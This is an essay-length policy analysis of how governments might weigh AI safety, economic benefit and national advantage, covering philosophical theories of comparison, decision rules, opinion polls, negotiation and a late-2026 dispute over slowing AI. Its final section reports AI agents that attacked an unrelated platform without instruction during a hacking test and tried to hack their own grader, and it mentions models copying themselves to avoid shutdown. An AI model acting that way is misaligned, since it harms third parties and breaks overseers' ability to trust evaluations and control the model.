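A weighted sum can never give this result, because it either ranks one option above the other or scores them equally, and if they score equally, the smallest improvement to either one breaks the tie.

The philosopher Donald Regan objected to Raz that people may not know which option is better, in which case step 1 is unfounded. Chang answers that ignorance cannot explain every case. If you taste coffee and tea and find neither tastier, no hidden fact is left to discover. Even a slightly more fragrant tea may be no tastier to you than the coffee. Chang also imagines an appointments committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither has shown more talent. Anyone who thinks the committee is mistaken must explain why careful people keep making this mistake despite having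 enough evidence.

Her answer is weaker for AI policy. Nobody is an authority on what is good for the world in the way people are on their own taste, and the forecasts are uncertain. *Hard Choices* also says that people need more confidence to act when more is at stake. You might keep walking to work if you were fairly sure you had turned off the kitchen lights, but you would want to be much surer that you had not left a baby in a hot car. By that standard, if one of two policies might lead to extinction, a minister would need to be very sure before concluding that neither is better.

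### Parity and vagueness

Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it proves incomparability. She proposes a fourth relation, parity, besides better, worse and equally good. Options are on a par when they are very different in kind but similar in overall value.

To show that such options are still comparable, Chang compares Mozart with Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor. Mozart is clearly more creative, so the two are comparable. If Talentlessi improved in tiny steps, each in a single respect, he would eventually be as creative as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no tiny step could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014) replies in *Heaps and Chains* that this argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing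 one grain from a heap never seems to stop it being a heap.

Parity would complicate even the rule that one policy is better than another if it is no worse in any respect and better in one. Suppose one policy mainly prevents accidents and another mainly prevents terrorism, and the two are on a par for safety. They are equal in national advantage, but the first brings slightly more economic benefit. On Chang's view, it does not follow that the first is better overall, because the extra benefit may be too small to decide between two such different kinds of safety. The rule works for policies with numerical scores because one score must be higher than, lower than or equal to another, which leaves no room for parity.

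In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, John Broome explains hard choices without adding a fourth relation to "better than", "worse than" and "equally good". Some colours are definitely redder than a certain orange, some are definitely not, and some are borderline cases. He thinks "better than" is vague in the same way. On the theory of vagueness he uses, a vague comparison stands for a set of precise ones and is definitely true only if all of them are true.

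In the minister's case, each set of weights could be one precise version of "better overall". Suppose that any weight for safety from 0.3 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest shared equally. Pacing is then definitely better than a halt, because it ranks higher at every weight in that range. But it is neither definitely better nor definitely worse than acceleration, because their order reverses at 0.41. If Broome is right, this indeterminacy does not come from ignorance, because there is no single correct weight for the minister to know.

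Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl also reject incomparability in *The case for comparability*. They argue that every comparative in ordinary language obeys a rule which, for "better", means that one of any two things is at least as good as the other. If so, one of pacing and acceleration is at least as good as the other, even if nobody can say which.

### What a policymaker should do

If ignorance is the problem, the minister should find out more about the likely effects and the values at stake, and meanwhile act on the best available estimate. Waiting for more information also affects the outcome, because developers will keep training models unless someone stops them.

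If Raz is right, reason permits choosing either of two incomparable policies, and more analysis will not rule one out. Chang reports Raz's example of a pear and a banana that are incomparable as desserts. For Raz, wanting the pear does not make it better but does make it rational to choose. Chang objects that if the desire matters, it should have counted in the comparison, and if it does not, it cannot settle the choice later. A government that calls two policies incomparable and then picks the more popular one faces the same objection, and has to explain why it left public support out of the comparison.

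If two policies are on a par, Chang says that people can "commit or drift". People commit when they put themselves behind something that one option offers, which creates a new reason to choose it. They drift when they take an option without standing for anything in it, perhaps because it is easiest. Ethicists at the University of Oxford apply the idea to medical decisions in which relieving suffering conflicts with prolonging life. They argue that it makes sense to think hard and choose actively instead of leaving the decision to chance. A minister who commits might announce that the government stands for a cautious approach to AI, and give that as the reason for pacing.

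But Chang's argument is about individuals who shape their own lives, whereas a minister's choices affect other people. A student who commits to philosophy can give up a lawyer's income without asking anyone, but it is much harder to see how a minister's commitment could give a patient a reason to accept a longer wait for a cure. Chang also says a person can undo a commitment a moment later, so other countries and companies would want the minister's commitment backed by a law or treaty.

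If "better" is vague, a government has some freedom of choice but also has to be consistent. Suppose that in January it rejects conditional pacing, which scores 60 for benefit and 70 for national advantage, and chooses acceleration. In February, before putting acceleration into effect, it switches to the only version of pacing still available, which scores 50 and 60. Each decision looks defensible alone, but together they leave the government with a worse version of pacing than it could have had.

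Given the scores in the table, January's decision was right only if safety deserves less than 41 per cent of the weight, and February's only if it deserves more than 47 per cent, so no weight justifies both. Broome tells a similar story about a student who must choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French forces. He concludes that such a person has definitely done something wrong, even if there is no answer to which choice was the mistake. He argues that it is hard to find any mistake at all on the views of Raz and Chang, which is one of his main reasons for preferring vagueness. The possibility of such a mistake is also a reason for governments to record how they weighed the values in an important decision, so that they notice if they later weigh them differently.

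### Weighted sums and the range of each scale

Whichever view is correct, the minister still needs a way to decide. Weighted sums are clear and consistent, and make it easy to see which changes to the weights would alter the decision. But a weight is meaningless until the minister knows what the top and bottom of each scale represent.

Suppose a safety score of 100 means no chance of catastrophe and a score of 0 means a 10 per cent chance. Acceleration, with a score of 20, has an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, and pacing has a 3 per cent chance. Now suppose an official redraws the scale so that 0 means certain catastrophe. Acceleration's safety score becomes 92 and pacing's becomes 97, while a halt stays at 100. With a weight of 0.5 for safety and 0.25 for each of the other two values, acceleration now scores 96 overall, pacing 81 and a halt 50. Acceleration wins easily, although the policies,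 forecasts and weights have not changed.

On the original scale, giving safety twice the weight of benefit meant that removing a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe was worth twice the whole difference in benefit between a halt and acceleration. Catastrophe was therefore 20 times as bad as losing that benefit. On the new scale, the same weights make it only twice as bad. Decision analysts avoid this problem by using swing weighting. They ask people to imagine every score at its lowest, choose the one they would most like to raise to the top of its scale, and then say how much raising each of the others would matter by comparison. People can judge these specific changes in the world more easily than "the importance of safety".

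Weighted sums also let a high score on one value make up for any failure on another. A safety score of 0 means a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe on the original scale. With equal weights, a policy with that score and 100 for both benefit and national advantage would tie with conditional pacing at 66.7.

Some advice doesn't depend on exactly how people weigh these values. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, ask how the prospect of superintelligence should change people's priorities, whatever they are now. They call this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction of change from each starting point. For example, they argue that avoiding catastrophic coordination failures between countries should matter more to almost everyone than it does in ordinary politics.

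The minister could use the same idea. If better tests raised the safety score of pacing from 70 to 80, pacing would win whenever safety had between 37 and 76 per cent of the weight, instead of between 41 and 68. Supporters of all three policies would have more reason to favour pacing, though some would still prefer another policy. As Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, the approach works only if a new circumstance affects different outlooks in similar ways. It also does not settle how people should weigh benefits that arrive eventually against benefits that arrive in time for people alive today.

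### Absolute priorities and minimum levels

A minister can avoid setting exchange rates between values by ranking them in order of importance. This is called lexical priority, after the way a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters are the same. The philosopher John Rawls gave basic liberties this kind of priority over economic gains. Someone who treats human survival as a sacred value in effect applies the same rule to AI.

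Lexical priority is simple, and no promise of future benefits can override the value ranked first. But if safety comes first, the minister must choose a halt even if acceleration scores 99.9 for safety and 100 for everything else. On the original scale, the difference is a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe. Benefit and national advantage would almost never affect a decision, because two policies hardly ever carry exactly the same risk. The choice would also depend on differences in risk too small for anyone to forecast. If national advantage came first, the minister would have to accept any danger for the smallest extra lead.

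If the minister tries to fix this by treating small differences in safety as ties, every policy may lose to another. Suppose that differences of less than 5 points count as ties, and that policies A, B and C score 70, 66 and 62 for safety and 60, 70 and 80 for benefit. B beats A because they tie on safety and B has more benefit. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because an 8-point difference in safety is too large to count as a tie.

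A minimum level avoids both problems. The minister first rejects any policy that scores below 60 for safety, which rules out acceleration whatever the weights, and then weighs the rest. With equal weights, pacing beats a halt by 66.7 to 33.3. Berlin took a similar view of freedom. He wanted people to weigh liberty against other values, but he wanted some frontiers that no government might cross. Companies can also plan for a minimum, and outsiders can check it.

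Berlin's frontiers, however, forbid acts such as torture or punishment without trial, whereas a minimum for safety limits a risk that no policy removes entirely. Someone therefore has to choose a number, and that number can determine which policy is chosen. Raising the minimum from 60 to 75, for example, rules out pacing and leaves only a halt. With a minimum of 60, companies also have a strong incentive to argue over a single point, because a policy that scores 59 fails. Several minimums together may exclude every policy. If the minister also demands at least 80 for national advantage, none of the three policies qualifies, and the minister must again decide which value should give way.

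### Planning for the worst

The maximin rule chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It is attractive for AI policy because it doesn't require probabilities, which nobody can estimate well. It seems to favour halting AI development, because the worst outcome of acceleration is extinction.

But extinction is also possible under conditional pacing, and maximin does not take probability into account, so an 8 per cent chance of extinction counts as no worse than a 3 per cent chance. Extinction is possible under a halt too if a rival country might build a dangerous AI in the meantime, or if another danger, such as an engineered virus, could kill everyone. In that case every option has the same worst outcome, and maximin cannot be used to choose between them.

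Applying the rule to the scores instead, by choosing the policy whose lowest score is highest, would bring back the common scale that the rule was meant to avoid. The choice would be pacing, whose lowest score is 60, compared with 20 for acceleration and 0 for a halt. Making that choice assumes that 60 for benefit is better than 20 for safety.

Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it made sense only when the probabilities are very uncertain, the other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept, and people care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees. AI policy arguably meets the first two conditions. It does not clearly meet the third, because a person with an incurable disease cares a great deal about the gains that a halt would prevent.

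The precautionary principle is looser. Under its milder forms, governments should not wait for proof of harm before taking protective measures, which is compatible with weighing costs and benefits. Stricter forms forbid a technology until its developers show that it is safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strict precaution rules out every option if people apply it evenly, because inaction has dangers too. In practice, people apply it to the danger they have in mind, so officials can use it either to stop a laboratory from training a model or to stop a government from letting a rival get ahead.

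### A parliament of moral views

A minister may be unsure which moral view is correct. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord have suggested that someone in this position imagine a "moral parliament", whose delegates represent moral views rather than voters. Each view gets seats in proportion to how likely the minister thinks it is to be right, and the delegates then bargain and vote.

Suppose the minister gives 40 seats to the view that weighs all three values equally, 25 to the view that gives safety a weight of 0.5, and 35 to the view that gives it 0.8. If each delegate votes for a single favourite, acceleration wins with 40 votes, ahead of 35 for a halt and 25 for pacing. But if the parliament votes on two policies at a time, pacing wins despite having the fewest first-choice votes. It beats acceleration by 60 to 40 and a halt by 65 to 35.

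In the parliament, a view with 5 per cent of the minister's confidence gets 5 per cent of the seats, so the minister does not need to compare how much is at stake on different moral views. If the minister instead multiplied the probability of each view by the value it puts at stake, even a small chance that the impersonal view is right could outweigh everything else, because that view counts trillions of possible future lives. Delegates can also trade, so those who care most about extinction might accept fast progress in medical AI in return for strict limits on systems that improve themselves.

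However, the result depends on details that have no agreed answer. As the example shows, a different voting rule can change the winner. So can the list of policies the delegates vote on, and nobody can say exactly what bargain imaginary delegates would strike. The minister also still has to decide how many seats each moral view gets, which means weighting moral views instead of goods.

### Hidden weights in official assessments

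Officials often weight values without appearing to, through the criteria they list. Suppose an assessment splits safety into misuse and loss of control, gives each policy the same score on both as it had for safety, and weights all four criteria equally. Acceleration falls from 73.3 to 60 and pacing rises from 66.7 to 67.5, so pacing wins. This gives safety half the total weight, yet officials could truthfully report that they treated all their criteria equally. Splitting national advantage into economic and military advantage instead would raise acceleration to 80.

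The top category of a scale can also set a weight without stating it. If the highest category in a risk register is "more than 1,000 deaths", an accident that kills 2,000 people and one that kills everyone get the same score for harm. Discount rates also set weights. In 2003 the American government told its agencies to assess regulations at rates of both 3 and 7 per cent a year. A benefit worth $100 in 50 years' time is worth about $23 today at the lower rate and about $3 at the higher one, so the choice of rate changes the benefit's weight nearly sevenfold. An assessment that measures lost revenue in dollars but describes the danger of extinction only in words may give extinction a weight of zero if the minister reads only the totals.

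*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, the 2026 system for scoring AI policies, is meant to make such choices explicit. It scores the text of a policy for safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Its weights and code are public so that users can change them. Within safety and security, for example, testing counts for 25 per cent, cybersecurity for 15 and protection of whistleblowers for 10. A pluralist should approve of the system's chart, which shows the five scores side by side instead of adding them up and so leaves the most contested weighing to the user.

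The scores still depend on many choices by the team. It picked five goals from a list of ten, leaving out labour, copyright, elections and international collaboration, among others. It interviewed 24 experts, who found the weights too abstract to criticise as numbers, as one would expect when nobody has said what real-world change a weight refers to. The team then adjusted the weights partly according to how much space each topic took up in a set of 91 model policies. But lawmakers may write at length about a topic because it is complicated, not because it matters most. Incident reporting took up little space, but the experts strongly supported it, so the team also took their support into account.

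Adding up the five scores would also count cybersecurity twice, because it appears under both safety and national security. The 20 policies that the team chose as models of safety averaged 53.3 for safety and 54.7 for national security. Most scores for individual criteria fall between 40 and 65, and this narrow range also affects the weights. If all policies score about the same on one goal and very differently on another, the second goal will decide most rankings even if both have equal weight.

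More importantly, the system cannot distinguish between clauses that promote, restrict or exempt something, so a law that exempted laboratories from safety tests could score well for testing. It therefore cannot give the minister the forecasts she needs of how safe and prosperous a country would be under each policy. But officials could follow its example by publishing the weights with their forecasts and letting readers change them. They could also state the weights at which the decision would change, which are 41 and 68 per cent for the three policies here.

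## Deciding among people who weigh the values differently

A minister who has decided how to weigh safety, economic benefit and national advantage still governs people who would weigh them differently. To find a policy those people can accept, the minister needs to know what they would give up, which many opinion polls on AI don't measure.

### What the public would give up

In a late September poll of 2,140 American adults, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans, and only 8 per cent thought too slowly (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing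 too fast*, 2026). About half rated promoting innovation as extremely or very important, and slightly fewer gave that rating to competing with China.

These answers give a rough ranking of goals but don't show how much of one goal people would give up for another. Suppose three voters all think AI is developing too fast. To cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the first would accept a delay of up to a month, the second up to a year and the third up to ten years. All three would give the pollster the same answer, but only the third would support a two-year pause to get that cut. Voters may also have different dangers in mind. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and a pause for safety tests would only postpone that.

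When a poll question mentions no trade-off, the result can depend on which answers the pollster counts as important. Gallup found that 79 per cent of Americans think it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans in June and found that only 43 per cent called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. But 22 per cent gave it little or no importance, so up to 78 per cent may think it at least somewhat important, which is close to Gallup's figure.

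Some pollsters do include the trade-off in their questions. Gallup did so in a nationally representative survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with American competitiveness in technology. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". Nine per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if that meant reducing the rules, and 11 per cent were unsure. Support for the rules was 88 per cent among Democrats and 79 per cent among both Republicans and independents.

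Other surveys framed the trade-off differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about making companies meet independent safety standards. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* asked in March 2025 about "strict rules to make AI safe and fair". Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports that Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development and a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. *AI Governance*, from the AI policy non-profit Fathom, set international coordination on AGI against full American control of the country's own AI.

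| Survey | Price of the cautious option | Cautious option | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Slower development | 86% | 9% |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Slower development | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, in Balara | Possibly losing ground to China | about 80% | about 20% |
| Change Research | Slower innovation | 62% | 20% |
| Fathom | Less American control over AI | 49% | 41% |

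Part of the variation comes from wording. Gallup asked about keeping existing rules, which sounds more moderate than introducing strict ones, and the alternative it offered was development at top speed. Support drops more when a policy would mean giving up national control. Fathom surveyed 2,036 people in early 2026, and 83 per cent supported slowing AGI until people understand the risks better. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that 47 per cent of the same sample supported international cooperation, but only 34 per cent did if it required the United States to cede control.

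Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* seems to contradict this. In a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, a majority preferred stricter rules even if that could give China the lead. But people can accept falling behind because of their own country's rules and still refuse to give foreigners a say in those rules. Many also may not think the United States has a lead to lose. Pew Research Center found that three times as many Americans named China as the more advanced country in AI as named the United States. Part of the majority for safety may therefore reflect expectations about who will lead, rather than a willingness to give up the lead.

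British respondents also chose safety over economic opportunity. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* surveyed 2,774 adults about this trade-off in six areas, including child safety and access to health service data. In every area, respondents favoured safety by between three and seven to one.

### Choosing between packages

In a conjoint experiment, people choose between policy packages and have to accept the parts they dislike along with the parts they like. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment showed each respondent nine pairs of randomly assembled proposals. A proposal's goal (people's safety or innovation) affected choices about four times as much as who wrote the rules (governments or technology firms) or their scope (national or international).

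The 12-point preference for safety means that people chose proposals aimed at safety about 56 per cent of the time, and those aimed at innovation about 44. In about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same goal, which pulls both figures towards 50. Where the goals differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 per cent of the time. That is a much smaller majority than Gallup's, probably because a regulation that promotes innovation sounds better than weakened safety rules. Lundgren and Tallberg also kept inattentive respondents in their main analysis, and careless choices push the result towards an even split.

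Even this experiment doesn't measure how much weight people give each value, because it didn't specify amounts of "safety" or "innovation". If researchers added amounts, they could estimate the trade-off. For example, suppose support for a package rose by 6 percentage points for each percentage point it cut from the risk of catastrophe, and fell by 2 percentage points for each month of delay. The average respondent would then accept about three months of delay to cut the risk by one percentage point. None of these surveys varied both amounts, so they show that most people would give up something for safety, but not how much.

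How much people are willing to give up for safety can also change while their values stay the same. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), a survey of 3,152 adults in June, found that Americans had become less optimistic about what AI will do for the economy, productivity and jobs. People who expect smaller benefits from AI think they would lose less by delaying it.

### Offers that make a dispute worse

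An average exchange rate between values would not describe people who refuse to trade them at all. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested how such people respond when offered more in return for a compromise. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, about half of whom supported Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises. They counted as absolutists if they rejected a compromise however great the benefit to their people. This group included 46 per cent of the settlers, 54 per cent of the students and more than 80 per cent of the refugees.

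Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, assigned at random. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- **The basic deal.** Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank, there would be two states, and Israel would absorb no Palestinian refugees.
- **The deal with money.** The United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- **The deal with a symbolic concession.** The Palestinians would also give up any claim to their right of return, which is sacred to them.

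The symbolic concession had no practical effect, because under the basic deal no refugees would return to Israel anyway.

Adding money to a deal made the non-absolutists less hostile to it, as an economist would expect, but made the absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Some experiments offered a life free of war and terrorism instead of money, and that backfired too.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Compared with the basic deal, they cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three quarters and roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among Palestinian students. Participants did not become more confident that the deal would work, so that does not seem to explain the change. Ginges and colleagues had predicted this effect because people seem to want both sides to suffer similar losses.

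The deals were hypothetical, and the experiments measured feelings and attitudes, not what people would do if their leaders signed one. The concessions made extreme opposition less common but did not turn opponents into supporters. That reduction could still matter to a leader who has to win an election.

In *Reframing Sacred Values*, Atran and Axelrod (2008) give an example of how money can insult people. They asked supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation a bomber's family should receive. The supporters found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and 1,000,000 much less acceptable than either, because a large payment makes it look as if the bomber died for money.

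### How far this carries over to AI

The closest case to AI is Iran's nuclear programme. The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012) quotes Atran as saying that material offers also backfired over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which had no religious meaning at first. So a technology can become sacred when people see it as a national right. At the Bletchley summit, Wu Zhaohui said all countries have an equal right to develop AI. If Chinese officials hold that right sacred, an American offer of trade in return for halting AI development could offend them, and they might respond better to a public statement that China has the same right as any other country.

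Within a country, people who believe that AI companies are gambling with human survival could see an offer of a share of the profits as a bribe. It might reduce their anger more if the companies admitted that they have exposed the public to a danger without asking.

Both examples are guesses. Settlers and refugees were asked about their homes after decades of violence, whereas few people have organised their lives around the pace of AI. Nobody knows how many people hold a sacred value about it, and ordinary incentives should work for everyone else. Fathom found that 71 per cent of Americans supported a public fund to share the wealth AI creates. *What Sustains Wars*, a later paper in the same line of research, warns that buying off committed opponents could well backfire, but accepts that groups competing for power also make many ordinary calculations.

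A symbolic concession, such as an apology or a show of respect for critics, can make people in an AI dispute willing to negotiate, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safer. They still have to agree on tests, delays or limits.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

People can support the same measure without agreeing on why it is right or which aim matters most. Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, a law requiring AI laboratories to protect their models from theft could win support from one legislator who wants to keep dangerous models from terrorists, another who wants to keep them from China, and investors who want to protect their investment.

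The Quinnipiac University Poll suggests that people with different worries about AI already agree on safety standards. Fifty-two per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own, yet 86 per cent supported independent standards. Even if the other 14 per cent all belonged to the smaller group, most of that group would still support the standards. Companies also accepted outside safety assessments in the White House accord of September 2026, which they made with a president who opposed slowing down.

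Agreement on a phrase is much less useful than agreement on a specific policy. Eight in ten Americans want "human control" of AI, but this could mean that a person approves every action or only that someone can switch the system off. Atran and Axelrod recommend using such ambiguity because it lets people compromise without feeling they have betrayed a principle. But to comply with a law, a laboratory has to know which meaning applies.

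People who support a measure for different reasons tend to stop agreeing when it has serious drawbacks. If better security required a six-week delay, the legislator worried about terrorists might accept it, while the one worried about China might think the delay did more harm than the theft it prevented.

### Exchange across issues

Sometimes a deal is easier to reach because people weigh the values differently. Suppose one legislator cares most about safety and another about national advantage, and they disagree about two issues. The invented points below show how much each legislator would gain by getting their way on each issue.

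| Issue | Safety legislator | Advantage legislator |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | 70 if required | 30 if not required |
| Permits for data centres | 30 if kept slow | 70 if made faster |

If they split the difference on both issues, each gets 50 points. If they instead trade, requiring the tests and speeding up the permits, each gets 70. If they had weighed the issues identically, they could not both have gained from the trade. The two people's points don't have to be comparable, since each only has to prefer the trade to the compromise.

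The exchange works only if the issues are separate. If the safety legislator expects new data centres to produce more dangerous models than the tests can handle, the permits undo what the tests achieved. The deal may also leave other people worse off. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 72 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac survey would oppose a new data centre in their community, and neither legislator's points take the neighbours into account.

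Someone who holds safety sacred may see any exchange as selling it. Experiments by Ginges and colleagues suggest that the other side should then give up something it also holds sacred, not just something useful. For example, a legislator who supports free enterprise on principle could accept a licensing law for the most powerful models if the other side publicly recognized that everyone else should be free to build AI without permission.

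### Conditional commitments

People who disagree about what will happen can agree in advance on what to do if one of them turns out to be right. For example, a company could promise to pause training if independent testers find that its models can copy themselves and avoid being shut down. A country could promise to slow its AI development if inspectors confirm that its rival has slowed too.

Ann, Ben and Cara, from the example about restraint, show when this works. Ann and Cara give catastrophe a weight of 100, and Ben gives it 30. Suppose the drawbacks of a pause always have a weight of 1. If the warning sign appears, a pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 3 percentage points, which is worth 3 to Ann and Cara but only 0.9 to Ben. If the sign doesn't appear, a pause achieves nothing. Ann and Ben put the chance of the sign appearing at 60 per cent, and Cara puts it at 2 per cent.

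| Person | Pause now | Pause only if the sign appears | Never pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | **1.2** | 0 |
| Cara (different forecast) | −0.94 | **0.04** | 0 |
| Ben (different values) | −0.46 | −0.06 | **0** |

Ann and Cara disagree about whether to pause now, but both prefer the conditional promise to either alternative. Cara thinks she will almost certainly never have to keep it, and would want to pause if she were wrong. Ben rejects the promise although he agrees with Ann about how likely the danger is. Seeing the warning sign wouldn't change his mind, because he already expected it and doesn't think 3 points of risk justify a pause.

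A higher threshold could persuade Ben. He would accept a pause after a warning so serious that pausing would cut the risk by 5 points, which is worth 1.5 to him. But that threshold would leave Ann and Cara with no protection against the lesser danger. Because they weigh the values differently, the three would still disagree about where to set the threshold.

Making a policy conditional on a rival's behaviour has the same limit. It can satisfy someone who opposes a pause only because they fear China would not join, but it offers little to someone who wants the American lead to keep growing, since both countries would pause.

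People also have to be able to observe a condition in time. The danger might arrive before the warning sign, or a company might reinterpret the condition once a pause became expensive. An outside tester and a threshold written down in advance reduce the risk of reinterpretation, but not the risk that the warning comes too late.

### Whether discussion changes minds

People would need fewer of these arrangements if discussion could bring their forecasts or values closer together. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people at a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the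 audience asked questions.

Eighty-nine people estimated, before and after the event, the probability that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Their average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, but that exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven broad ranges and 61 per cent chose the same range both times.

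| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The people who knew the most changed their estimates the least, even though they had started no higher than the newcomers and so had just as much room to rise. This fits the adversarial collaboration, whose well-informed participants hardly changed their forecasts. Newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points in about an hour and became more confident.

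The event was a book talk, not a structured deliberation where people receive balanced material and discuss it together. The audience chose to attend, the main speaker helped write the study, and there was no comparison group. An equally good speaker on the other side might have moved the newcomers in the opposite direction. The result is better evidence that people new to the subject are easily persuaded than that the arguments are right. It is also a reason to expect poll results on AI to change as more people hear the debate.

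It also provides little evidence about values. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73 to 85 per cent. But the question included no trade-off, and people who come to see a danger as greater will give it more priority even if their values haven't changed.

*Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) describes discussions that were closer to real deliberation. Participants considered how AI assistants should answer difficult questions, and their support for a proposed policy rose after they evaluated each clause. They may have understood the policy better, or they may have warmed to it because they had worked on it. The policy covered what assistants should say and did not address how fast to develop AI.

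*Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, by An, describes a registered experiment that would test values more directly. Participants rate the importance of three policy objectives. Some then choose repeatedly between AI traffic systems that differ in efficiency, safety and the data they collect, while others read a neutral description. Everyone then rates the objectives again. If ratings change only in the group that made choices, making trade-offs will have changed people's stated priorities, and surveys that ask about priorities before mentioning trade-offs will be a poor guide to what people would choose.

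## The dispute over slowing AI development, September to December 2026

In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company asked the industry to slow down, and the American and Chinese governments replied within two days. By early December six companies had promised audits, the two governments had agreed to tell each other about AI incidents, and two companies had briefly held back their own work, but nobody had agreed to a general slowdown.

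### From the first essay to the deadlines for auditors

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September and gave two reasons for writing it. First, he thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test of their hacking ability. Nobody had told the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the grader that scored them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei expected far worse from a more capable swarm with the same faults.

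He also explained why he saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when an open letter called for one. The models of that time could barely act or deceive, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn from current models what can go wrong, so developers now have a use for extra time.

The plan had three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, as banks sometimes do with supervisors. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei distinguished this "pacing" from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had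 done so.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI, publicly agreed with the essay within a day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, according to Goertzel's *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). These responses did not commit any of them to act. Anthropic made the plan's one firm promise, which covered only the first step. Amodei said the second step would need government support because the law makes some kinds of coordination between companies difficult.

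Trump answered on Sunday from his golf resort in Ireland. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen". He accepted that there could be guardrails, without naming any, but said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the companies that they set the pace and could simply agree not to build superintelligence. In Congress, the Republican speaker Mike Johnson wanted safety measures that would not give up the US lead over China, while the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted action to slow development, but neither offered concrete steps.

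Anthropic had already answered part of Sacks's challenge. In a passage that Stephen Downes quotes in a commentary on Amodei's essay, it said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider deliberation it thought was missing. This reasoning applies to a demand that Anthropic stop alone, but not to the suggestion that the leading companies stop together, except where the law prevents them from agreeing to do so.

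Beijing had a different complaint. Amodei had also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun objected to fearmongering and confrontation and called for "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In these remarks, Guo neither offered nor refused to slow Chinese AI development.

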